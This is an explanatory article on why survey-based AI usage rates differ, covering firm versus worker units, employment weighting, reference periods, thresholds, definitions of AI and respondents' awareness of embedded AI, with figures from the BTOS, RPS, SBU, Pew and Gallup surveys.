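# Measuring AI adoption when people are unsure what counts as AI

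## What an AI usage rate counts

An AI usage rate is the share of people, workers or firms that a survey records as using artificial intelligence in a stated period. Statistical offices, central banks and university researchers publish many such rates, and economists look to them for signs of how fast AI is spreading, whether it is changing employment and productivity, and whether the heavy investment in it can last. Most of these rates rely on self-reports, usually with no record of actual behaviour to check them against.

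Published rates of AI use differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve Board staff note, compares three careful surveys from late 2025. About 18% of US firms used AI. About 41% of workers used generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request, in their jobs. About 54% of the labour force worked at firms that used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 78% worked at firms that used AI of some kind. The four figures are arithmetically compatible, but whether they are all true depends on what each one counts and how people arrived at their answers.

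### The surveys and their latest readings

The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees, split into six panels so that each business receives the questionnaire once every twelve weeks for a year. The respondent reports whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. A few examples follow the question, including machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition.

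The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming produce the 41% figure from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. They ask people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The questionnaire defines the term and names ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. Each quarterly round gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses.

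Both of the higher figures come from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), a monthly survey of business executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. In November 2025 the bank's researchers asked executives about their firms' use of seven listed technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles, data processing with machine learning and text generation with large language models. They received 1,032 responses.

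| Figure, late 2025 | Survey | Who answers | What the answer is about | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | BTOS | Someone at the business | AI in any business function, last two weeks | Firms |
| 41% | RPS | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI in their own job | Workers |
| 54% | SBU | Senior executives | Large language models at their firm | Employment |
| 78% | SBU | Senior executives | Any of seven kinds of AI at their firm | Employment |

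The two SBU figures make the cleanest comparison in the table. The same executives answered for the same firms, and the Atlanta researchers weighted the answers the same way. Only the range of technologies differs, which accounts for the 24-percentage-point gap between the figures.

Rates have risen since. In the BTOS, the share of firms using AI went from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, but they come from a reworded form. The question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026), following the change in official terminology that the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The RPS figure reached 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative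 Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). As of Allen's note in April 2026, the SBU had included its AI questions only once.

Other surveys of individuals give even higher rates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of eleven listed tasks, based on questions asked in March 2026 in the bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS). The rate is higher again when personal use counts too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives 62% for generative AI use at work or in personal life in May 2026. The same paper notes that the work surveys have started to disagree about the trend, with one team reporting a fall in generative AI use at work, while Bick and colleagues and the polling company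 Gallup report continued growth.

### Units and weights

An AI usage rate can be a share of people, workers or firms. A rate for firms can count every firm equally or weight each one by its number of employees. The weighted version, called an employment-weighted rate, is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI. It is easy to misread, because a rate of 78% doesn't measure how many of those employees have ever used AI themselves.

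The choice matters because firms vary so much in size. In the population figures that Allen reproduces, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms and provide about 27% of employment. Firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of employment.

A made-up example shows how much this alone can change a rate. Of ten firms, one has 410 employees and the other nine have ten each, for a total of 500. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI.

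- Counting firms equally, two out of ten use AI, or 20%.
- Counting by employment, the two firms have 420 of the 500 employees, or 84%.
- Suppose that 200 people at the large firm and five at the small one use AI in their own work. Then 205 workers out of 500 use it, or 41%.

The three rates in this example are 20%, 84% and 41%, even though every answer is accurate and everyone agrees on what AI is. The weights also determine how much a single mistake changes a rate. If the large firm's respondent wrongly says no, the equal-count rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the employment-weighted rate falls from 84% to 2%. The same mistake at the small firm would lower the employment-weighted rate only to 82%.

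Real data show the same effect on a smaller scale. From one set of BTOS answers, covering November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI and that the employment-weighted rate was 32%. The reason is that large firms report more use. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. More recent numbers give much the same gap. Willison's chart of BTOS rates runs from 21% to 24% for the size classes below 50 employees, and up to 40.7% for firms with 250 or more, averaged over six surveys to early October 2026. Combining those rates with Allen's population shares gives about 23% when every firm counts once and about 34% when employees do. (The second number is probably a little low, since it treats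 a firm of 250 and a firm of 50,000 as equally likely to use AI.)

### Reference periods and thresholds

The numerator also needs rules, including a reference period, which is the stretch of time the question covers. The BTOS covers two weeks. The RPS question ("do you use") is in the present tense and gives no dates, so people decide for themselves how recent their use must be to count. The headline HTOPS figure includes any use on the job, however long ago. A firm that tried a chatbot in March and dropped it should answer no to the BTOS in June, but the employee who tried it could still correctly count as a user in the HTOPS figure.

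The other rule is the threshold, which is how much someone must use AI to count as a user. Several surveys of workers record how often they use it, so analysts can apply different thresholds to the same people.

| Survey of workers | Any use | Use in a typical or recent week | Daily use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RPS, November 2025 (generative AI) | 41% | 35% | 12% |
| HTOPS, March 2026 (AI) | 55% | about 39% | about 13% |
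| Gallup, autumn 2025 (AI) | almost half | nearly a quarter, several times a week | 12% |

The RPS row comes from Allen's note. The Gallup figures come from TechSpot's report on a survey of more than 22,000 employed adults. The weekly and daily HTOPS figures are calculated from the Census Bureau's finding that, among the 55% who had used AI at work, 24% had used it every day in the previous week, 46% on some days and 30% not at all. So roughly one worker in six counts as an AI user in the headline figure but had not used AI at work in the week before answering.

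The three surveys nearly agree on daily use, at 12% or 13%, but differ on occasional use. Some of the agreement on daily use may be luck, since the surveys took place months apart and the RPS covers only generative AI. But the pattern is what one would expect if occasional users are the least sure whether they count as AI users. Someone who has a chatbot open all day can answer more easily than someone who pasted one paragraph into it in February. In the Gallup figures reported by Stockton in *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, half of US employees used AI at work at all in early 2026 and 28% used it daily or weekly, and either figure could accurately be reported as a usage rate.

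Thresholds for firms are harder to set, because a business could count as using AI when one employee does or only when management has bought something. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function. Some respondents evidently didn't count their workers' use as use by the business. Light use is common among executives too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms actively used AI and that more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

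### How people arrive at an answer

So far the answers have been taken as correct. Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. In an imaginary example of these steps, the manager of a building firm with 30 employees opens the BTOS form.

A manager answering the survey first has to work out what the question means (comprehension), including whether dictating site notes into a phone counts as the "voice recognition" in the list of examples. The manager then has to remember two weeks of other people's work as well as their own (retrieval). The estimator may price jobs with an AI tool and never have mentioned it. Next, the manager decides whether what they remember fits the question (judgment). They may be unsure whether the estimator used the tool last week or three weeks ago, and the use may seem too trivial to report.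 Finally, the manager chooses among the options on the form, which include "do not know", and decides whether to answer honestly.

An error can enter at any step and go in either direction. A *false no* is a "no" from someone who did use AI as the survey defines it, and a *false yes* is a "yes" from someone who did not. If the estimator used the tool last week on the firm's business without the manager's knowledge, the firm's "no" is a false no, even though the manager understood the question. If the manager counts a trial that ended in the spring, the firm's "yes" is a false yes. The two kinds of error offset each other in the total, so a published rate can be close to the truth even when many of the individual answers are wrong.

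Both definitions depend on how the survey defines AI, so one person can correctly give different answers to two surveys. A worker who uses only a machine-learning tool for sorting images would be right to say no to the RPS question about generative AI. The same worker would count as a user in the HTOPS, whose definition covers computer systems that learn, reason, perceive or make decisions.

Researchers cannot tell from a table of results which step went wrong, so they use cognitive interviews, in which people answer a draft question and then explain how they understood it and how they reached their answer. The interviewer follows up with probes, which for an AI question might be "What were you thinking of when you answered?" or "Did you count the spelling checker?" The method grew out of work in the 1980s that applied cognitive psychology to surveys. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong's guidelines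 recommend at least two rounds, so that the second can test changes made after the first, and cite general advice of 5 to 15 interviews per round. An interview should last about an hour.

With samples that small, cognitive interviews can show that a misreading exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn against using such interviews for statistical estimates. They add that people probably think harder about a question in a test than in the actual survey, particularly if they are being paid. A busy manager filling in an online form is likely to give the phrase "any of its business functions" much less thought.

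### Concealed use

Some people who have used AI answer no even though they understand the question and remember using it, because they prefer not to say so. This is a form of social desirability bias, the tendency of people to adjust their answers towards what others would approve of, even in anonymous surveys.

In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) looked for underreporting by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and that of fellow students. The averages were about 60% for the students' own use and about 90% for their peers', according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. The two should be close, since everyone in the sample is also somebody's fellow student. When the researchers showed students the gap and asked what might explain it, the students mostly pointed to shame and fear of seeming unable to do the work.

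This is decent evidence that some students hide their use, but weak evidence of how many do. KQED noted that students may be understating their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. The follow-up survey collected only students' opinions about the cause, which can't establish how much of the 30-point gap comes from each explanation, so it would be a mistake to treat 90% as the true rate.

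Concealment at work can distort a survey of firms without distorting a survey of workers. An employee who hides chatbot use from the boss may still admit it in an online questionnaire. The worker survey then records the use correctly, while the firm survey records a false no from a manager answering in good faith. Early surveys of generative AI at work found a fair amount of use without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the difference between surveys, given how much AI use executives now report. Allen also suggests that the pressure on respondents may have reversed. When firms were worried about chatbot security, cautious respondents had reason to deny using chatbots. By 2025, senior executives had reason to claim AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would produce false yeses in the kind of survey that gives the highest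 figures.

### How much of the spread comes from ambiguity

In *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, Crane, Green and Soto (2025) reviewed 16 earlier surveys and found rates from 5% to about 40% among firms and from 20% to 40% among workers, with much higher use in some occupations such as programming. They concluded that differences in measurement explain part of the spread, but they gave more importance to the rapid growth that appeared wherever there were data over time. They also noted that an employment-weighted firm rate should normally exceed a worker rate, because it counts every employee of a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves.

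Allen applies that point to the newer figures, attributing much of the gap between 41% of workers and 54% of employment to weighting, and the much lower BTOS figure largely to its sample. That sample resembles the population of firms, with about 90% of responses from businesses with fewer than 50 employees, against 38% in the SBU. Allen puts units and samples first among the causes, followed by the framing of the questions and the possibility that BTOS respondents think only of substantial use. Respondents' knowledge comes next, but Allen thinks it unlikely to be the main cause, since only 10% or 11% of BTOS respondents say they do not know whether their business uses AI. Social desirability comes last, as a possibility that needs more research.

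The ranking seems to give too much weight to units and samples. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which appeared after Allen's note, reports an employment-weighted BTOS rate of 32%. This can be compared directly with the SBU's 78%, because both figures are weighted by employment and date from around November 2025. Weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys and leaves 46 unexplained. The wider range of technologies on the SBU list cannot fully explain the remaining gap either, because the SBU rate for large language models alone, at 54%, is well above the BTOS rate for AI of every kind. The two-week limit probably explains little of the gap, since counting only use in the last week instead of any use lowers the rate among workers in the RPS by less than six points.

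An AI usage rate also depends on how the question is worded, who answers it and which firms take part. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and three co-authors, St. Louis Fed, 2026) attributes most of the gap between worker and firm surveys to wording. There is strong evidence for this, since the BTOS rate almost doubled when the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. Participation may also distort the rate. Only about 10% of businesses responded during the BTOS supplement on AI, and if the other 90% use AI more or less often than those that replied, improving the question won't correct the rate.

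Comparing the BTOS with the RPS suggests that wrong answers also play some part. The share of workers who use AI cannot be larger than the share employed at firms where somebody uses it. In the BTOS supplement, firms with 41% of employment reported that their workers used AI. In the RPS, 41% of workers said they used generative AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if practically everyone at those firms used it and practically nobody elsewhere did. Even if we count only the 35% of workers in the RPS who used it in the last week, about six in seven employees at those firms would have to be users. The RPS includes government employees and the BTOS does not, but that seems unlikely to explain the mismatch. More probably, many people who answer for businesses do not know what their colleagues are doing, or some workers say yes too readily.

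Ambiguity about "AI" and "use" therefore explains part of the spread. It cannot explain all of it, because the ten imaginary firms produced rates from 20% to 84% without any confusion, and a manager who understands the question perfectly can still be wrong about the estimator. The headline figures are not enough to determine how much of the spread ambiguity explains. Finding out would require asking firms and workers differently worded questions about the same behaviour, or interviewing them about what they thought the words meant.

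## What people take "artificial intelligence" to mean

Whether an answer is a false no or a false yes depends on how the survey defines AI. Statistical offices can choose from more than one definition, and these differ on whether some very ordinary software counts as AI. Survey respondents seldom see any of these definitions and mostly rely on their own idea of what AI is.

### Official definitions and five test cases

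The best-known definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose standards many statistical offices follow. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. Its objectives can be explicit or implicit, and systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt once in use. The European Union's AI Act has an almost identical definition, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain it with examples.

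The *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), from an expert group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, recommends a different definition for household surveys. Austria's statistics office adapted it from the European Parliament's. Under this definition, AI means technologies that "imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity" and allow a technical system to perceive its surroundings, process what it perceives and solve problems in pursuit of a goal.

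The OECD wording describes what a system does with its input, while the Austrian wording compares the system with a human mind. The table applies both, along with the Commission's stricter reading of the AI Act, to five familiar kinds of software. The OECD and Austrian columns follow the wording literally, since neither body has ruled on these cases.

| Software | OECD wording | Commission's reading of the AI Act | Austrian wording |
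| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression in a spreadsheet | Yes, it derives a formula from data and predicts | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | Yes | Probably, since it learns from examples |
| Chess program that calculates moves but does not learn | Yes, it makes decisions | No | Yes, it imitates reasoning and planning |
| Route planner that finds the shortest path on a map | Yes, it makes recommendations | Unclear | Yes, it plans |
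| Chatbot that runs on a large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot is the only example that is easy to classify, and only because it runs on a language model. A shop's help window that picks from a dozen scripted replies follows rules that people wrote, and the Commission does not count such software as AI.

The regression and the spam filter are harder to separate than the table suggests. A regression fits a formula to past data and uses it to predict new cases. The Commission excludes linear and logistic regression from the definition, grouping them with well-established methods that have a limited capacity to analyse patterns. It also gives a spam filter that learned from labelled emails as an example of AI. But logistic regression is a standard way to build such a filter, because it can learn which words make a message likely to be spam. Whether a filter counts as AI could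 therefore depend on the mathematics inside it, which hardly any email users could report.

Chess programs and route planners are similarly hard to classify. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) lists among the exclusions a chess program that assesses positions without learning from experience. The National Law Review gives the example of programs that rely solely on minimax, which looks several moves ahead and assumes that the opponent will always make the best reply. Yet minimax is a search method, and the Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" in its list of AI techniques. A route planner is also a search program, so it could be classified either way, but one that predicts traffic with a model trained on past journeys is fairly clearly AI. Lawyers commenting on the draft guidelines in Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines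 on AI systems* (2025) seem right to say that the examples "appear to lack an obvious underlying logic".

The Commission wrote the guidelines to help companies work out which products the law covers, and it warns against applying the definition mechanically. A regulator can decide hard cases one at a time, but thousands of survey respondents need a rule they can apply in a few seconds without help.

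The looser wordings, by contrast, let in too much. An ordinary thermostat senses the temperature, processes the reading and solves the problem of keeping a room at 20 degrees, which satisfies the second half of the Austrian definition. Only the word "infers" excludes it from the OECD definition. Statistik Austria, whose definition the ITU group adopted, used a different one in its 2023 survey of businesses. It defined AI as technologies that imitate intelligent behaviour and carry out particular tasks with a degree of independence, and a thermostat arguably meets that definition too.

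The ITU group knew that technical language confuses people, so it recommended its definition for questionnaire designers and for training interviewers, and advised keeping such language out of the questions. This is sensible, but it means that someone who has a spam filter and says they do not use AI may be wrong by the statistical office's definition, even though they read the form correctly.

### What respondents picture

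The most useful evidence on respondents' own definitions comes from Gallup, which needed questions about AI for its 2026 World Poll in more than 140 countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 cognitive interviews with users and non-users of AI, which local interviewers conducted in Britain, Colombia, India and South Africa in November and December 2025.

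Interviewers began by asking participants what AI meant to them, without giving examples. Participants generally talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the predictive systems that businesses use. Some South African participants called AI in general "ChatGPT", even when they had a different tool in mind, so people who had only used a competitor could answer yes when asked whether they had used ChatGPT.

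Gallup then tested a definition that described AI as enabling computers and other devices to do "things that usually require human thinking", which is similar to the Austrian wording. It confused more people than it helped in all four countries. The final version instead lists common uses (writing text, creating images, audio and video, and answering questions) and names specific tools, which vary by country. Earlier in the survey, Gallup asks whether people have heard of AI, and those who have not skip the questions about use.

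The interviews also showed that "daily", the highest frequency category in the draft, combined people who used AI once a day with those who used it many times a day. The two groups used AI very differently and felt differently about it, so Gallup split the category. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), 49% of chatbot users used one at least once a day, and about two thirds of those did so several times a day or almost constantly. The close agreement among worker surveys on daily use could therefore hide large differences in how much people use AI.

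The non-users Gallup studied mostly gave reasoned answers too. One from India explained that AI tools improve with more training data. Lau and Nugroho find this encouraging but provisional, and plan to watch during the poll how well non-users understand the questions.

With about a dozen interviews per country, Gallup could learn that people equate AI with chatbots, but not how many do. Gallup defines AI in terms of writing, making images and answering questions, so its poll will largely measure generative AI. A factory worker who uses machine vision to spot faulty parts would have good reason to say they don't use AI. The wording is probably still the right choice for a global poll, since people in all four countries found the alternative definition confusing.

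Larger surveys suggest that many people, but far from all, identify AI with chatbots. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports what first came to mind when Pew's respondents thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned generative AI or language models, bringing the total for generative AI to 42%. Robots and science fiction came to mind first for 8%, search engines for 3% and virtual assistants for 2%. These first associations don't show everything people count as AI, since someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still count a voice assistant if asked about it.

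Two other questions in the same survey show that many people count more than chatbots as AI. When Pew asked how often people "interact with" AI, 66% said at least several times a week, but only 34% of adults used a chatbot that often. So at least 32% of adults were counting something other than their own chatbot use. The phrase "interact with" may be part of the reason, since people can interact with a recommendation or a search summary without feeling that they have used anything. This complicates Gallup's finding, because people may think of chatbots when asked what AI is but apply the term more widely when asked how often they encounter it.

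For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven put an existing Ipsos question to 500 US adults in October 2025, asking whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and others search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic they had never used. Among people who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 31% of those who also considered society. Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. An equally possible explanation is that people who already dislike AI bring up its effects on society.

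Ideas of AI also differ between social groups. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), younger participants and those who knew less about AI tended to define it with words like "smart" and "intelligent", while older and better-informed participants preferred "artificial" and "fast". People with long experience spoke of training, models and programs. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from the public, and 10% compared it to a brain and 5% to a library. Someone who thinks of AI as a program has more reason to count a spam filter as AI than someone who thinks of it as a brain. If such ideas vary with age or education, part of any gap in reported usage between old and young, or between graduates and others, may come from differences in what people call AI.

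### Recognising AI in everyday products

In December 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Pew tested whether 11,004 US adults could recognise everyday uses of AI (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*). The survey asked six multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and a "not sure" option. One question offered a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep alongside a thermometer, an at-home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter.

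| Everyday use of AI | Share who identified it |
| --- | --- |
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations from past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that recognise faces | 62% |
| Music playlist recommendations | 57% |
| Email services that sort out spam | 51% |

Three in ten adults got all six right, and 31% got two or fewer. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 53% got all six right, compared with 14% of those who had gone no further than high school.

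The quiz probably overstates how readily people would think of these products in an ordinary survey. A blind guess had a one in four chance of being right, and people knew from the question that one of the options used AI. The question "Do you use AI?" doesn't prompt anyone to think of a junk mail folder. Which quiz answers counted as correct also depended on how AI was defined, because a spam filter that uses only a hand-written list of banned words would fail the Commission's test.

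Pew also found that people who recognised more AI reported more contact with it. Among those with full marks on the quiz, 44% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12% of those with two or fewer correct answers. Some of that difference must reflect actual contact, since heavy internet users did better on the quiz and presumably come across more AI. But some of it probably comes from people with similar habits applying the term differently.

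Pew does not appear to have repeated the quiz. The closest later measure is how much people say they have heard about AI. The share answering "a lot" rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. This is a weak substitute, because a person can hear about ChatGPT every day without learning how email services catch spam. As recently as February 2026, one in ten US adults were not sure whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

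### Changing the label

If people attach different ideas to "AI" and "computer program", changing the term in a question could change the answers even when the software is the same. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues ran two experiments on this with online participants, mostly from Britain (*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, 2021). In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". They rated the system on six properties, such as complexity and familiarity, without seeing a description of it.

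The choice of term affected familiarity most, explaining 44% of the variation in those ratings. Participants found artificial intelligence less familiar than computers, computer programs, algorithms and automated systems. One of the three familiarity items was whether the thing was "something I encounter in everyday life", which is close to a question about usage. This suggests that, at the time, fewer people would have said yes to a survey about "AI" than to one about "algorithms", even if they had the same phone.

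However, the term made no significant difference when participants judged whether the system could outperform a human at thirteen specific tasks, such as forecasting the weather or diagnosing illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison led people to treat every term as "not a human". A concrete task may instead give people something to judge other than the label, which would support Gallup's decision to define AI by what it does.

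In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work made by a manager or by a system given one of six names. The name affected how fair and trustworthy people found the decision, with "algorithm" scoring higher than "artificial intelligence" on both. Earlier research had found that people trust machines and managers about equally to assign work. The experiment reproduced this finding when the system was called a "computer program" or "robot", but not when it was called an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence". That comparison had only about 45 people per condition, so the difference could partly be chance.

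Neither experiment measured reported use, and both predate ChatGPT, which has surely made "artificial intelligence" more familiar. The switch to "Super Intelligence" in the BTOS was a rough test of how a new label affects reported use, and the rate hardly changed. But businesses may well have recognised the new term as the government's name for AI, so we can learn little from the switch about labels that bring different things to mind.

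### How national surveys word the question

The ITU group collected questions on AI use from national and international household surveys, and they differ on almost every point that matters.

| Survey | What the question calls it | Products named | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, 2025 | AI tools that generate text, images or other content | ChatGPT, DeepL, Copilot, Google Bard | Ever |
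| Brazil, 2025 | AI tools | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, WhatsApp's Meta AI | Three months |
| Slovenia, 2024 | Generative AI tools | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, LLaMA, Midjourney, DALL-E | Three months |
| Eurostat model, 2025 | Generative AI tools that create content | The same six as Slovenia | Three months |
| United Kingdom, 2023 | AI, then AI chatbots | None | One month |
| South Korea, 2023 | Services based on AI technology | None | None given |
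| UN Development Programme, 2025 | AI tools | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot | Twelve months |

In Austria, the survey question names the translation service DeepL, so someone who uses no other AI tool can answer yes. In Brazil, the same person would have to decide whether a translator is a tool "such as" ChatGPT. In Britain, the question was how far people had "chosen to use" AI in their day-to-day lives, so someone who gets automatic playlist recommendations could reasonably answer "not at all". In South Korea, the question was which areas of AI services people knew or had experience of, so the answers don't separate knowledge from use. These surveys could produce very different rates in countries with identical habits.

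The ITU group reports that, in its members' experience, broad questions such as "Have you used AI?" often work badly. It recommends asking about specific activities, like generating an image, or about areas of life, like education, and only about use that people are aware of. People recognise activities more easily, but questions about them go out of date. Questions about areas of life stay current for longer, but people may not connect a particular tool with "education" unless the question gives an example. The group wants more cognitive interviews before it chooses between the two approaches.

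A survey question can be vague even if it names a product instead of asking about "AI". Ipsos (2026) asked 264 Americans who said they had used Google Gemini how they had used it, allowing more than one answer. Only 39% had typed a question into the Gemini app or website, while 47% had seen an AI summary above ordinary Google results and 32% had used Gemini features inside another product such as Gmail. Because Google uses one brand name for all of these, "Have you used Gemini?" is nearly as open to interpretation as "Have you used AI?".

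Another approach is to define several types of AI and ask about each. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, a survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. Of these, 68% had used generative AI at work and 74% had used AI of some type, so asking about the other types added only six points. The sample came from an online panel and does not represent public sector workers as a whole, but the small difference suggests that most people who reported another type of AI also reported generative AI. Even with definitions, respondents are unlikely to keep the types separate. The paper's introduction gives facial recognition as an example of "perceptive AI", but the definition it reproduces describes forecasting staff levels and missed appointments.

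### Why the meaning shifts

Most people learn what "AI" means from the products that carry the name, and those products have changed quickly. By July 2023, 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT. In February 2026, 44% told the Pew Research Center that they used it. Before chatbots became common, people had less reason to associate AI with typing a question and getting an answer. Pew used to introduce its question on how much people had heard about AI by explaining that the technology learns human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". It dropped the explanation in 2026, when those would no longer have been the obvious examples.

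Statistical offices have changed their emphasis as well. Statistik Austria's 2023 business survey covered seven technologies. Among firms that used AI, text recognition and processing was the most common, at 54%, and language generation came fifth, at 23%. Two years later, the Austrian question for households covered only tools that generate content. The change of focus is clear, even though businesses and households use different technology.

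People can also stop counting a technology as AI once it becomes routine, a tendency that computer scientists call the AI effect. Chess programs were once a showpiece of AI research, but the Commission now excludes the simpler ones. The low score for spam filters in Pew's quiz may be another example, though a single survey cannot show that the public ever thought of them as AI.

Meanwhile, companies are adding AI to familiar products without renaming them. Two hypothetical people could keep the same habits from 2022 to 2026 and still change their answers about how often they interact with AI. One has a fitness tracker and automatic playlists and never uses a chatbot. In 2022 she says she interacts with AI several times a day, but by 2026 she takes "AI" to mean ChatGPT and answers "less often". The other searches Google throughout the day. He answers "less often" in 2022 and "several times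 a day" in 2026, when AI summaries appear above many of his results. Her contact with AI has not changed, but his has increased.

In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who say they interact with AI at least several times a day rose from 27% in December 2022 to 36% in February 2026. The question did not define AI, so the rise combines greater use, the addition of AI to existing products and changes in what people count as AI. The two percentages alone cannot show how much each contributed. If people came to count fewer things as AI, the surveys could even have understated the increase.

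Product lists keep the meaning steadier until they go out of date. Austria's 2025 question still named Google Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini the year before. Keeping an old list misses newer tools, but updating it may create a series break, after which figures are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Pew changed its question about chatbots between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of them, "Have you ever used" one, and 33% of all adults said yes. In 2026 it asked everyone, "Do you ever use" one, and 49% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should say yes to the first question and no to the second, so the new wording should, if anything, have lowered the rate. Most of the 16-point rise is probably real, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

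## Whether unnoticed use counts as use

Whether someone counts as an AI user may depend on whether they notice the AI, as when an AI summary appears above their Google results. *Knowing use* is use of an AI system by someone who knows it is AI, and *unnoticed use* is use by someone who doesn't. Most unnoticed use involves *embedded AI*, which is AI built into a product that people buy or use for another purpose, such as search, email or accounting software. But some use of embedded AI is knowing use, such as clicking a button marked "Summarise with AI" in an email program.

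### Users and subjects

People can come into contact with an AI system without using it. Suppose a company scores job applications with AI. The recruiter who reads the scores and picks whom to interview uses the system. The applicants are its subjects rather than its users, because the scores are for someone else to act on. This is true even if the job advert warns them about the scoring.

A workable rule is to count people as users if they give a system a task or act on its output for their own purposes, and as subjects if the system produces output about them for others. The table applies this rule to some common situations.

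| Situation | User? | Aware that it is AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A searcher takes an answer from the AI summary | Yes | If they notice the label |
| A searcher scrolls past the summary | No | Possibly |
| A manager switches on automatic meeting notes | Yes | Yes |
| A colleague relies on the notes, thinking a person took them | Yes | No |
| A participant speaks at the meeting but never opens the notes | No, a subject | Possibly |
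| A driver follows a route based on predicted traffic | Yes | Often not |
| A customer gets help from a support agent that is a machine | Yes | If the company says so or the customer guesses |
| AI scores a job applicant | No, a subject | Sometimes |

The three people at the meeting could all give different answers about the same software, and a survey that counts only knowing use would record only one of them as a user. A survey can also miscount people who contact customer support. A customer who mistakes an AI support agent for a person will not report using AI, while one who mistakes a scripted help window for AI may report use that never happened.

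Some products make people both users and subjects of AI. A social media feed predicts what will keep a person scrolling, which serves the company, but the person also reads the posts it selects. It is therefore debatable whether scrolling counts as using AI, even when the person knows how the feed works.

### Product use and awareness in the Gallup survey

The best-known figures on unnoticed use come from a survey that Gallup ran with Telescope, an organisation that works on the responsible development of technology. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports the answers of nearly 4,000 US adults surveyed online in late November and early December 2024. Gallup asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, and whether they had used each of six kinds of product in the same week.

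To the general question, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were not sure. But 99% had used at least one of the six products, and 83% had used at least four.

| Product | Used in the past week |
| --- | --- |
| Weather apps or websites | 87% |
| Streaming services | 83% |
| Online shopping | 82% |
| Social media | 81% |
| Navigation | 81% |
| Voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa | 50% |

Half of the people who said no had used five or six of the products, and another 37% had used three or four.

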